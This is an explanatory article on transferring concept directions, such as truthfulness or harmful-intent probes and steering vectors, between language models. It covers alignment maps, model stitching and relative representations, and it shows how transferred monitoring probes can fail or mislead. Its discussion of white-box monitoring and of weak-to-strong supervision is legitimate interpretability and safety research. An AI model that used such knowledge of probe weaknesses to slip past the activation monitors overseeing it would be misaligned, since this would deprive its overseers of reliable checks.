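# Transferring probes and steering vectors from weaker to stronger language models

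## Concept directions and why they cannot be copied between models

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers before it produces a word. Researchers can often find a direction among those numbers that corresponds to a concept, such as truthfulness, positive sentiment or harmful intent. They can use it to detect the concept in text the model is processing, or to push the model's output toward the concept. The direction is specific to the model in which they found it. Transferring it means translating it so that it works in a second model, ideally without new labelled examples. Engineers want to do this because they replace models often and would otherwise need new detectors each time. Safety researchers also want it because the second model may be so capable that people can no longer label its examples reliably.

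### Hidden states, probes and steering vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The model then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update to each vector and adds it. A token's hidden state after a given layer is the sum of its initial vector and all the updates so far. It is also called an activation or a residual-stream state. The model's width is the number of entries in the hidden state, and its depth is the number of layers. Probe studies often use the hidden state at the last token because it can contain information from all the preceding text.

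To find a concept direction, researchers need texts with labels. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used true and false answers to the questions of TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions, and positive and negative Yelp reviews. They ran the texts through a model, recorded a hidden state for each, averaged the two groups separately and subtracted:

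Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀

Here μ₁ is the average hidden state for texts with the concept, μ₀ is the average for texts without it, and Δμ is the mean difference.

Suppose a model had a width of only two. Two positive reviews give the hidden states (4, 1) and (2, 3), which average (3, 2). Two negative reviews give (1, 2) and (1, 0), which average (1, 1). The mean difference is (3, 2) − (1, 1) = (2, 1). Used as a probe, it is multiplied entry by entry with a hidden state, and the products are added to give a score. The first positive review scores 2 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 9 and the second scores 7, while the negative reviews score 4 and 2. Any cut-off between 4 and 7 separates the groups.

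The same vector can also steer the model. Adding it to the state (1, 0) of the second negative review gives (3, 1), which raises the score from 2 to 7. The later layers then work from a state that resembles those of positive reviews. In real interventions, researchers scale the vector they add. Sadeghi and Becker add a‖h‖w, where w is the direction at length one, ‖h‖ is the length of the hidden state and a is a strength such as 0.1. A higher probe score does not guarantee that the model's output changes in the intended way, so researchers have to measure that separately.

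Many probes are trained with logistic regression, which adjusts the weights until they separate the labelled examples well, and so accounts for how widely the examples within each group scatter. The mean difference ignores that scatter, but it can still serve as both a probe and a steering vector. Contrastive activation addition, a common steering method, uses the mean difference, up to scale, as its steering vector.

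### Measuring what a transfer keeps

The usual metric for a probe is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random text with the concept above a random text without it. The toy example has four such pairs and the probe orders all four correctly, so its AUROC is 1. If the first negative review had scored 8 instead of 4, it would have outranked the positive review that scored 7, and the AUROC would be 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means that the probe ranks texts backwards, which can only be detected with labels.

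A transferred probe also needs a reference. The natural one is a native probe, which researchers compute directly in the target model from labelled texts. Since guessing already earns 0.5, retention counts only what lies above it:

retention = (transferred AUROC − 0.5) / (native AUROC − 0.5)

In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) moved mean-difference probes among six models. On TruthfulQA, the native probes scored 0.87 and the transferred ones 0.82, so the transferred probes retained 86% of the native probes' margin above 0.5 (0.32 / 0.37). Retention was only 74% when the same transferred probes were compared with native probes trained by logistic regression, which did better on this task. A retention figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which native probes were used for comparison.

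Retention also overstates how well a probe transfers when the native probe is nearly perfect, because AUROC values bunch up near 1. Sadeghi and Becker found retention of 81–91% across their model pairs. When they converted AUROC into the distance between the two groups' scores, measured in standard deviations, retention fell to 65–79%. Steering vectors have no AUROC, so researchers compare the change in behaviour from a transferred vector with the change from a native one.

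### Why a copied direction fails

The six models that Alpman and Altun used show how little two recent models need have in common:

| Model | Layers | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 2,560 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 4,096 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 42 | 2,560 |
| Gemma-4-12B-it | 48 | 3,840 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 32 | 4,096 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 32 | 4,096 |

A probe with 2,560 weights cannot score a state with 4,096 entries. Even when two models have the same width, as Qwen3-4B and Gemma-4-E4B-it do, their depths may differ, so researchers have to decide which layer of one corresponds to which layer of the other. They mostly do this by convention. Alpman and Altun used the layer at 60% of each model's depth, and Sadeghi and Becker used one at about 44%.

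Equal width and depth would still leave the orientation of the coordinates, which is arbitrary. Consider a block that maps a hidden state x to F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x). The matrix W_in reads the state, the nonlinear function σ acts on the result, and W_out writes the update back. Choose any rotation or reflection Q of the hidden-state space. Replace x by Qx, W_in by W_in Qᵀ and W_out by Q W_out. Since QᵀQ is the identity, the new block computes

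Q W_out σ(W_in Qᵀ Q x) = Q F(x),

and adding the update to the state gives Qx + QF(x) = Q(x + F(x)). The rotation cancels before the nonlinearity and returns after it, a derivation that *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) credits to Ashkboos and colleagues.

If an engineer treats every matrix that touches the hidden state in this way, *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that the model's outputs stay the same for every input. The symmetry is exact for models that normalise their states with RMSNorm because, as *ARO* (2026) explains, RMSNorm commutes with rotations. The symmetry is not quite complete for models that use LayerNorm instead, because LayerNorm also subtracts the average of a state's entries, which singles out one direction.

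Rotating the toy model's states by a quarter turn, so that each state (x, y) becomes (−y, x), shows what this does to a copied probe. The four reviews move to (−1, 4), (−3, 2), (−2, 1) and (0, 1). The mean difference becomes (−1, 2) and still gives scores of 9, 7, 4 and 2. The copied direction (2, 1) gives 2 and −4 for the positive reviews and −3 and 1 for the negative ones, which is an AUROC of 0.5. Two random directions are rarely this close to perpendicular in two dimensions, but they usually are in 4,096 dimensions, where their cosine is typically about 1/64.

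In practice, training produces some preferred axes. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) attributes them to Adam, the standard training algorithm, whose updates depend on the choice of axes. This effect does not seem to give separately trained models the same orientation. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared nine independently trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small open model, and found that their orientations looked, to a first approximation, like uniform random draws from all possible rotations and reflections. Concept directions therefore need to be translated even between separately trained copies of the same architecture.

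Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tested direct copying between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. This pair avoids the obvious obstacles because both models have 32 layers and a width of 4,096. They trained linear probes on one layer of each model, at 80% of the depth, and applied them unchanged to the same layer of the other. In the trivia tasks, some probes predicted which answer the model would choose and others predicted which answer was correct. The probes averaged an AUROC of 0.966 on their own model and 0.480 on the other, with individual copied results ranging from about 0.20 to 0.70. We would expect this scatter if a copied direction overlapped with a useful one only by accident, sometimes with the wrong sign.

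Copied probes for unsafe replies did no better, at 0.497.

The information was still present in both models. When Bakker and Louizos instead described every text by its similarity to a shared list of examples, trivia probes transferred between these two models with a score of 0.940. Those probes also read all layers at once, so the comparison changes both the coordinates and the number of layers. But within a single model, standard probes gained little from reading all layers instead of the chosen one, so the coordinates are the more likely cause of the improvement. The result covers only one pair of models, but it matches the prediction of the rotation argument.

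### The supervision problem

Because the labels are attached to the texts, anyone who still has the labelled texts can run them through the new model and compute that model's own direction for the concept. Alpman and Altun think this takes few resources and is usually preferable to transfer. They see a use for transfer when the texts are lost, private or held by another company. The problem is harder when nobody can produce the labels.

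*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Human reviewers could not reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model answers questions about it honestly. A native honesty probe for such material would need those judgments as labels. The supervision problem is that people may be unable to label the material a stronger model can handle, even though they can label what a weak model handles.

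Transfer might let researchers use a concept direction in a strong model on material that people cannot judge. They would find the direction in a weak model, on material that people understand, and map it into the strong model using unlabeled texts. It is doubtful whether the direction would then work on the harder material, because the mapping can at best reproduce a distinction that exists in the weak model, and a distinction that matches the truth on easy texts may not match it on hard ones.

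Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, who introduced the idea of weak-to-strong generalization, used labels instead of directions. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, used its predictions to label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on these imperfect labels. When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between the supervisor's performance and that of GPT-4 fine-tuned on correct labels. Burns and colleagues had reasoned that a strong model already has good internal representations of such tasks, so weak labels only need to elicit those representations. Recovery was much poorer on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. They also warned that the experiment may understate the difficulty of humans supervising stronger future models. GPT-4 had trained on text by humans who perform these tasks well, and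 future models may imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's.

### The convergence hypothesis

Translating a concept direction between models assumes that they hold similar structure in different coordinates. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed a reason to expect this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They conjecture that networks converge toward a shared statistical model of reality as they grow, even when trained on different data, objectives and media. They argue that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and that larger models are better able to find those that do. To measure agreement, they take the dot product of a model's internal vectors for each pair of inputs and compare the resulting tables across models. In their experiments, better language models shared more nearest neighbours with vision models, but the score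 reached only 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether that is a lot. They also suggested that each model's capacity limits the agreement, which matters when one model is small.

Two models can agree on every similarity and still represent a concept along different directions, because rotating all of a model's states together changes no dot product. In the toy example, the dot product of the two positive reviews is 4 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 11 before the quarter turn and (−1) × (−3) + 4 × 2 = 11 after it. The two versions of the toy model agree on every similarity, yet the copied probe performs at chance. Perfect agreement would guarantee that some rotation maps one model's states onto the other's. The hypothesis, if true, therefore suggests that a simple translation between the models exists, but a probe would still need to be translated.

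Later measurements suggest that models' representations agree only partially. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common similarity scores rise with the width of the models and the number of layers compared, even when the representations are unrelated. After they corrected for this, the apparent global convergence largely disappeared, but agreement on near neighbours remained. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the comparison set from 1,024 image–caption pairs to 15 million, the neighbour overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. This damages the claim that text and image models converge. It matters less for moving a probe between two language models, because overlap between models of the same medium held steady under the same enlargement.

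In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared concept directions between models. They represented each concept by the average state of its members, standardised the states, fitted one rotation for each pair of models and tested it on inputs not used in the fit. Between language models, the step from one concept to another, such as from cat to dog, pointed in nearly the same direction, with a mean cosine of 0.91. The positions of single concepts matched at only 0.36, partly because a constant offset between the models affects positions but cancels out of the steps between them. A mean difference is also a step between two averages, so the offset cancels there too. The concepts tested were everyday categories such as kinds of animal, so directions for truthfulness or harmful intent may not line up as well.

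## Fitting a map between two models

The most direct way to translate a concept direction is to fit an alignment map, a function that estimates the target model's hidden state for a text from the source model's hidden state for the same text. Researchers run a set of anchor texts through both models and fit the map to the resulting pairs of hidden states. The anchor texts need no labels and can be ordinary prose. Fitting the map doesn't involve any particular concept, so one map can translate any direction found at the layer it was fitted on.

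### From shared texts to paired states

Sadeghi and Becker ran 6,400 Wikipedia sentences through their models, each once in full and once cut off halfway. They kept the hidden state at the last token of each of the 12,800 texts. Using only the last token works even when two models split the same text into different tokens.

In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) wanted a pair for every token, so they matched each target token with the first source token that ends at the same character of the text or later. If the target model splits "unhappy" into "un" and "happy" while the source model keeps the word whole, both target tokens are paired with the source state for the whole word. The first pair is slightly flawed because the source state already reflects letters that the target model has yet to process.

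The next step is to choose the layers. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) matched them by similarity rather than relative depth, using SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis). For each layer, SVCCA first keeps only the directions along which the states vary most. It then finds one direction in each model such that the scores along the two correlate as strongly as possible across the same tokens, then a second such pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The average of these correlations indicates how closely the two layers are linearly related. Chen and colleagues fixed a layer in the smaller model and took the layer of the larger model with the highest average. In Google's open Gemma-2 models, this paired layer 20 of the 2-billion-parameter model with layer 33 of the 9-billion-parameter one, both about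 three quarters of the way through.

A high correlation does not show that two layers do the same job. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, trained ten copies each of two kinds of image classifier and tested whether similarity scores could match each layer with the same layer in another copy. A score closely related to SVCCA picked the correct layer 12.5% of the time for the network with eight blocks and 8.3% for the one with twelve, exactly the rates expected by chance. This matters less for translation, because the best layer to pair with is whichever one a linear map can predict well.

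Researchers then centre the states by subtracting each model's average over the anchor texts. The two averages can be far apart for reasons unrelated to any concept, and after centring, the map captures only how the states vary around them. Adding the averages back gives the map its offset.

The last step is to test the map on texts that played no part in the fit. The usual measure is

R² = 1 − Σ‖h_B − ĥ_B‖² / Σ‖h_B − h̄_B‖²

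where h_B is the target model's true state, ĥ_B is the map's estimate and h̄_B is the average target state. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the map does no better than giving the average every time. Sadeghi and Becker's maps between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models reached 0.48 to 0.70 on held-out Wikipedia text, so they left between 30% and 52% of the variation unexplained. R² mostly reflects the directions along which states vary most, and a concept may lie elsewhere. A map with a mediocre R² can therefore carry a particular probe well, and a map with a good one can lose it.

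### Least squares, ridge and Procrustes

Write xᵢ for the centred source state of text i and yᵢ for the centred target state. Two tables of sums contain everything the three common methods need:

S = Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ and C = Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ

S records how the source model's coordinates vary together, and C records how the target model's coordinates vary with them.

Least squares chooses the matrix M that makes the total squared error Σ‖yᵢ − Mxᵢ‖² as small as possible. The solution is

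M = C S⁻¹

Ridge regression adds a penalty, α times the sum of the squared weights in M, and its solution is

M = C (S + αI)⁻¹

Orthogonal Procrustes minimises the same error as least squares but allows only rotations and reflections. Its solution starts from the singular value decomposition C = UDVᵀ, which splits C into a rotation or reflection, a stretch along the axes, and another rotation or reflection. Dropping the stretch leaves

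Q = UVᵀ

The four toy reviews and their quarter-turned copies from the previous section illustrate the three methods. After centring, S is diagonal with entries 6 and 5, and C has the rows (0, −5) and (6, 0). Least squares gives a matrix with the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which sends (x, y) to (−y, x), the exact quarter turn. Procrustes gives the same matrix. Ridge with α = 1 gives the rows (0, −0.83) and (0.86, 0), which is the quarter turn with some shrinkage. The least squares and Procrustes maps send the mean difference (2, 1) to (−1, 2), the direction that worked in the turned model.

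A map fitted by least squares can represent any linear relation, including one that stretches some directions and squeezes others. It preserves straight lines and averages, so it sends the source model's mean difference to the difference between the two groups' mapped averages, but it does not preserve lengths or angles. Its weakness is the number of weights it has to fit. A map between two models of width 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights, and 12,800 texts give only about three examples for each weight in a row. If there are fewer texts than entries in the source state, S has no inverse. Even with enough texts, S⁻¹ divides by the variance along each direction, which can turn noise into large weights where the source states hardly vary.

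The ridge penalty shrinks the map's weights most along these directions. Along a principal direction of the source states with total variance e, ridge multiplies the least-squares answer by e / (e + α). With α = 10, a direction with variance 100 keeps 91% of its weight, and one with variance 1 keeps 9%. This suppresses noise, but it would also suppress most of a concept that the source model encodes along a low-variance direction. Researchers choose α by trying several values on held-out anchor texts, and Sadeghi and Becker used 3,200 texts for this. This favours an α that gives good predictions on ordinary text, which may not be the best α for a given concept.

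Procrustes preserves all lengths and angles when the target model is at least as wide as the source. When the target is narrower, it drops some directions and keeps those that the two models share most strongly. Because it cannot stretch anything, it cannot amplify noise, but it also cannot correct for real differences in scale. At the layers Sadeghi and Becker studied, hidden states had a length of about 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma. An overall difference in scale is easy to fix by rescaling the direction after the transfer, but Procrustes cannot correct for one model stretching some directions more than others.

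How much these constraints help depends on the amount of data. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, used all three kinds of map to move the weight changes from fine-tuning into a wider image model. With a single batch of alignment inputs, unpenalised least squares lowered average accuracy on eight tasks by 16.4 percentage points, a ridge-type map lowered it by 1.1, and Procrustes raised it by 5.8. With two batches, the changes were −6.5, +0.8 and +7.8. Concept directions differ from weight changes, so the ranking needs to be tested separately for probes, but unpenalised fitting on scarce data should do similar harm.

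### From stitched image networks to language models

Researchers first fitted such maps to find out whether two networks had learned the same thing. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) joined the lower layers of one image classifier to the upper layers of another. When joined directly, the combined networks misclassified more than 99% of images. They worked once a linear layer, called a stitching layer, was trained to connect the two parts. The network that supplied the upper layers had an error rate of 43% on its own. When its first four convolutional layers were replaced with those of a second network trained on the same images, the error rate was 46%, and when all five were replaced, it was 50%. When the replacement layers came from a network trained to recognise places, the error rates were 54% and 65%, so the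 later layers were more specific to the task than the earlier ones.

In an experiment on how image features change when an image is rotated or rescaled, Lenc and Vedaldi fitted about a million weights from 1,000 images. Plain least squares overfitted badly here too, and ridge regression did much better.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, defined a stitching penalty as the error of the stitched network minus the error of the network that supplied its upper layers. The penalty was at most about 3 percentage points at any layer between networks of the same architecture that differed only in their random starting weights, and at most about 5 between a network trained on labels and one that learned its features without labels. When they used an untrained network for the lower half as a control, the penalty was high, especially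 at later layers, so the linear layer was not simply learning the whole task by itself. They took the results as support for the "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks arrive at roughly the same internal representations. They also found that lower layers from a stronger, wide network improved a weaker, narrow one, but not the reverse.

Both teams trained the stitching layer on the task itself, using image labels. Chen and colleagues changed this when they brought stitching to language models. They trained two affine maps together, T↑ from the smaller model A to the larger model B, and T↓ from B to A, to minimise

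MSE(T↑(h_A), h_B) + MSE(T↓(h_B), h_A) + α MSE(T↓(T↑(h_A)), h_A) + α MSE(T↑(T↓(h_B)), h_B)

where MSE is the mean squared difference between two vectors. The first two terms are reconstruction losses, and they ask each map to predict the other model's state for the same token. The last two are inversion losses, which penalise the maps when a state that goes across and back does not return to where it started. Chen and colleagues set α to 1 after finding that the inversion terms improved the maps. They used 180,000 passages of web text, and since the models in each pair share a tokenizer, every ordinary token gave a pair of states.

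They then tested the maps by stitching, which means running one model up to the chosen layer, mapping its states into the other model, and letting that model finish the computation. They measured the next-token loss, which is low when the stitched network gives high probability to the tokens that actually follow. The percentages compare each stitched network with the intact model that supplied its final layers.

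| Pair | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller | Larger to smaller and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) | 3.29 (+4.7%) |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9.1%) | 2.81 (+1.4%) |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8.3%) | 2.66 (+13%) |

A loss of 2.36 corresponds to choosing evenly among about 11 tokens, and a loss of 3.28 to choosing evenly among about 27. Mapping the Gemma 2B model's states into the 9B model therefore made predictions considerably worse, while mapping in the reverse direction raised the loss by only 8.3%.

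Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to the weaker model, which limits what the stitched network can do. That fits GPT-2, where the upward stitch scored almost exactly what the smaller model scores alone. It cannot fully explain Gemma's result, because the 2B model scores 2.52 alone and the stitched network scores a worse 3.28. Much of the drop in performance must come from the map, or from upper layers that need something the mapped states lack. The percentages also make the asymmetry look more general than it is, because the larger model sets a harder standard. In absolute terms, the upward stitches for Pythia and GPT-2 predicted text better than the downward ones.

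The small increases in the last column show that the larger model's states can be compressed into fewer dimensions with little damage. This is not evidence that the smaller model represents the same things, because a state mapped into the smaller model's coordinates and back never passes through any of the smaller model's layers.

Gorbett and Jana found a clearer asymmetry between models from different families. They mapped only the final hidden state and decoded it with the other model's output head. On 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, Qwen2.5-7B alone answered 70% correctly and Llama 3 8B 58%. Accuracy was 68% when Qwen's states went through Llama's output head, but 48% when Llama's states went through Qwen's. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 42% to 28% when its states went through Qwen's head. Differences of a few points mean little with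 so few questions, but the direction was the same in all five pairs.

They also report that linear alignment fails almost entirely at early and middle layers and appears only in the last one or two. That seems to conflict with Sadeghi and Becker, whose maps between model families worked at 44% of the depth. Both findings can hold if a map that is too inaccurate to transfer a whole state can still transfer a single direction well enough.

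### How steering vectors and probes transfer

A concept direction can go through a map in two ways, and the right one depends on its use. Suppose researchers have fitted a forward map and, separately, a reverse map:

h_B ≈ M h_A + c

h_A ≈ N h_B + d

If a steering vector δ moves the source state from h_A to h_A + δ, the mapped state moves by

(M(h_A + δ) + c) − (M h_A + c) = Mδ

The offset cancels, so the steering vector for the target model is Mδ.

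A probe w gives the source state the score wᵀh_A. In the target model only h_B is available, so the source state has to be estimated with the reverse map:

wᵀh_A ≈ wᵀ(N h_B + d) = (Nᵀw)ᵀh_B + wᵀd

The last term is the same for every text, so it does not affect the ranking. The probe for the target model is therefore Nᵀw, the original probe multiplied by the transpose of the reverse map. Lenc and Vedaldi had already noted that transforming an image's features with a matrix before applying a classifier is equivalent to multiplying the classifier by the matrix's transpose. Chen and colleagues used both rules for language models.

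A small example shows why the rules differ. Suppose a text has source state (s, t) and target state (s + t, t), where s measures positive sentiment and t measures truthfulness. The forward map has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The reverse map recovers s by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, so its rows are (1, −1) and (0, 1).

In the source model, (0, 1) is both the steering vector and the probe for truthfulness. Multiplying it by the forward map gives the target model's steering vector, (1, 1). For example, a source state of (3, 2) corresponds to a target state of (5, 2). Raising t by one changes the source state to (3, 3) and the target state to (6, 3), a change of (1, 1) in the target. Multiplying (0, 1) by the transpose of the reverse map gives the target model's probe, which is also (0, 1) and reads the second coordinate, t.

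Swapping the two vectors causes errors. Used as a probe, (1, 1) gives (s + t) + t = s + 2t, so a false statement with positive sentiment can score higher than a true one with negative sentiment. Used as a steering vector, (0, 1) moves the target state from (5, 2) to (5, 3). This corresponds to moving the source state from (3, 2) to (2, 3), which raises truthfulness by one but also lowers sentiment by one.

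The two rules agree when the map is a rotation. The inverse of a rotation Q is its transpose, so N = Qᵀ and Nᵀw = Qw, which is also what the steering rule gives. The rules agree for every direction only when the map preserves lengths and angles. Sadeghi and Becker used a Procrustes map as a control because the choice of rule makes no difference with it.

The fitted N is not simply the inverse of M, even when the two models have the same width. For example, if two models each have one coordinate, scaled to the same spread, and their values correlate at 0.8, the best prediction in either direction multiplies by 0.8. Mapping a value to the other model and back therefore multiplies it by 0.64. Chen and colleagues' inversion losses discourage this shrinkage, while Sadeghi and Becker fitted each map separately.

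If the reverse map N is fitted separately by least squares, the transferred probe Nᵀw is exactly the probe you would get by scoring every anchor text with the source probe and training a linear regression to predict those scores from the target model's states. The same holds for ridge regression. The transferred probe is therefore, in effect, trained on the source probe's outputs, much as Burns and colleagues trained a strong model on a weak model's labels.

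Under these rules, transferring a steering vector from a small model to a large one uses the upward map, which did badly in the Gemma test. Transferring a probe in the same direction uses the downward map, which did better.

### What a working stitch proves

A stitched network can perform well even when its two halves represent different information. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed this in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They trained one image network to recognise grey handwritten digits and another to name the colour of plain patches that contained no digit. They then joined the colour network's lower layers to the digit network's upper layers and trained the stitch on the patches, with each of the ten colours standing for one digit class. The stitched network was 100% accurate at every layer where they tried it, compared with 99% for the digit network on digits.

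They then replaced the lower network with ten clusters of random vectors, one for each class, and again matched the digit network's accuracy. With clustered noise and a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, accuracy was about 5% at the first two junctions, 97% at the third and 100% from the fourth on. In another test, they cut a digit network, rejoined it to itself, and trained the stitch with every label shifted by one, so that the correct output for a 7 was 8. The stitched network learned the shifted labels, especially when the cut was at later layers.

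Smith and colleagues think that stitching succeeds in these cases because both sides form well-separated clusters. The geometry supports this explanation, because an affine map can send ten cluster centres to any ten points if the centres span nine dimensions. Training on labels finds such a map whether or not the pairing of clusters makes sense. The control used by Bansal and colleagues does not rule this out, because it was an untrained network, which does not produce well-separated clusters.

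Balogh and Jelasity compared a stitch trained on labels with direct matching, in which the map only has to reproduce the target network's states. They stitched networks to themselves and checked whether each layer was identified as most similar to itself, as it should be. Direct matching got this right every time, while stitches trained on labels got it right 64% of the time for one architecture and 24% for the other. They also trained detectors to tell the receiving network's ordinary states from the ones the stitch produced. In most cases, the detectors did this almost perfectly for label-trained stitches. These stitches produced unnatural states that happened to make the upper layers give the right answer. Where direct matching produced a network that worked well, its states looked ordinary.

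The maps that carry concept directions between language models use direct matching on neutral text. The target for each text is the other model's state for that same text, so the map cannot learn to treat a 7 as an 8. With thousands of varied texts, it also has far more to match than ten cluster centres. If someone paired the texts at random, a flexible map might still fit its training pairs, but it would predict held-out pairs no better than the average state does. Least squares, ridge and Procrustes also have exact solutions, so a poor fit cannot result from stopping training too early, as it can for stitches trained step by step.

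*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that direct matching can be too strict because it ignores which directions the later layers use. A map can score poorly for missing variation that has no effect on the output. Chen and colleagues' procedure partly solves this, since they fitted the maps to states and then judged them by next-token loss. Because the maps weren't optimised for that loss, a good result is stronger evidence than the same result from a stitch trained on it. Balogh and Jelasity's evidence also comes only from image classifiers. In their test between separate copies of a network, direct matching found the corresponding layer 92.5% of the time for the convolutional network but only 25% for the transformer, the architecture that language models use.

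Correlations in the anchor texts are harder to guard against. Smith and colleagues also made a set of images in which each digit had its own background colour. A map fitted from a colour network to a digit network by direct matching on those images could predict much of the digit network's state from colour alone, even on held-out images of the same kind. But it would fail on images where the colours no longer matched the digits.

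The same could happen with text. If confident statements in the anchor texts are mostly true, a map could send a weak model's direction for confidence partly onto a strong model's direction for truth. Held-out text from the same source would not reveal the mistake. Sadeghi and Becker's maps did fit other kinds of text less well, with R² falling from 0.48–0.70 on Wikipedia sentences to 0.13–0.47 on the reviews and question–answer pairs they used for their concepts. Testing whether a map mixes up confidence and truth requires texts with confident false statements or tentative true ones, and someone has to know which are true.

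## Describing texts by their similarity to shared examples

Researchers have to fit a new alignment map for every pair of models. A relative representation avoids this step. It describes a text by its similarity to each anchor text in a fixed list, with all similarities computed within one model. When two models use the same list, their descriptions of a text have the same length and order, so researchers can apply a probe trained on one model's descriptions to the other's.

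### Anchors as coordinates

If h(x) is a model's hidden state for text x and a₁, …, a_k are the anchor texts, the relative representation of x is

r(x) = (sim(h(x), h(a₁)), …, sim(h(x), h(a_k)))

The usual similarity measure is the cosine, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It depends only on the angle between the vectors. Each anchor gives one coordinate, so 300 anchors give 300 coordinates regardless of the model's width.

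Suppose a text has the hidden state (3, 4) and two anchors have the states (1, 0) and (4, 3). The text's cosine similarity is 3 / (5 × 1) = 0.60 with the first anchor and 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96 with the second. The table shows what happens to these similarities when the same change applies to every state in the model.

| Change | Text | First anchor | Second anchor | Relative representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
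| None | (3, 4) | (1, 0) | (4, 3) | (0.60, 0.96) |
| Quarter turn | (−4, 3) | (0, 1) | (−3, 4) | (0.60, 0.96) |
| Multiply by 10 | (30, 40) | (10, 0) | (40, 30) | (0.60, 0.96) |
| Subtract 3 from the first entry | (0, 4) | (−2, 0) | (1, 3) | (0.00, 0.95) |
| Double the second entry | (3, 8) | (1, 0) | (4, 6) | (0.35, 0.97) |

A text's similarities to the shared examples stay the same if a model's activations are rotated or uniformly rescaled, but change if the activations are shifted or stretched unevenly. Two models that differ only by a rotation and uniform rescaling therefore give the same description of a text, and nobody has to work out the rotation between them.

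A linear probe on these coordinates gives each anchor a weight wⱼ and adds up the weighted cosines. If ĥ denotes a hidden state scaled to length one, the score is

Σ wⱼ (ĥ(x) · ĥ(aⱼ)) = ĥ(x) · (Σ wⱼ ĥ(aⱼ))

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear probe on the scaled hidden state, and its direction is a weighted sum of anchor states. Transferring the probe means keeping the weights and recomputing the sum with the target model's anchor states. In the example, weights of −1 and 1 give the direction (−0.2, 0.6) in the original model and (−0.6, −0.2) in the turned model, which is the same direction after a quarter turn.

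This method translates a direction without estimating millions of map weights, but it can only produce directions that are sums of anchor states. It also works only if the angles between texts are similar in both models, which Procrustes maps also assume. In *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, Maiorca (2026) gives a reason to expect similar angles. The data and the task determine which inputs a network has to treat alike, while the random initialization and the architecture determine the coordinates.

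### Exchanging parts of networks without a stitching layer

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues introduced the method in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication* (2022) and tested it on autoencoders. An autoencoder has an encoder that turns an image into a vector, here of 500 numbers, and a decoder that reconstructs the image from the vector. The researchers trained autoencoders from five random starts on each of four image collections, then connected the encoder from one run to the decoder from another. In a second set of autoencoders, the decoder received not the image's vector but the cosines between that vector and the vectors of 500 anchor images, in both training and testing.

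When the encoder came from another run, the average squared error of the reconstructions rose from 1.58 to 100.56 with raw vectors, but only from 2.78 to 8.16 with relative representations. Relative representations lose some detail, since their error was higher even with the original encoder, but they make the parts largely interchangeable. Their error with an encoder from another run was 2.83 on handwritten digits and 18.03 on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories.

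These networks had trained with relative representations from the start, which may have encouraged the encoders to store information in angles. Existing language models had no such training, so a closer test for them comes from Moschella and colleagues' experiment with four pretrained text encoders (two versions of BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa). They trained classifiers on each encoder and applied them to the others, measuring F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. When sorting questions by type, classifiers that used relative representations scored 88 on their own encoder and 76 on another, while classifiers that used raw vectors scored 21 on another encoder. When classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative, the corresponding scores were 85, 72 and 50.

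The anchors did not have to resemble the texts being classified. A review classifier moved from an English encoder to a Spanish one scored 83 with translated reviews as anchors and 79 with matching sentences from English and Spanish Wikipedia. The raw version, without anchors, scored 44. With a Japanese encoder, the classifier scored only 66 with either kind of anchor, so matching anchors do not guarantee that two models arrange texts in the same way.

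### Correcting for offsets and uneven scales

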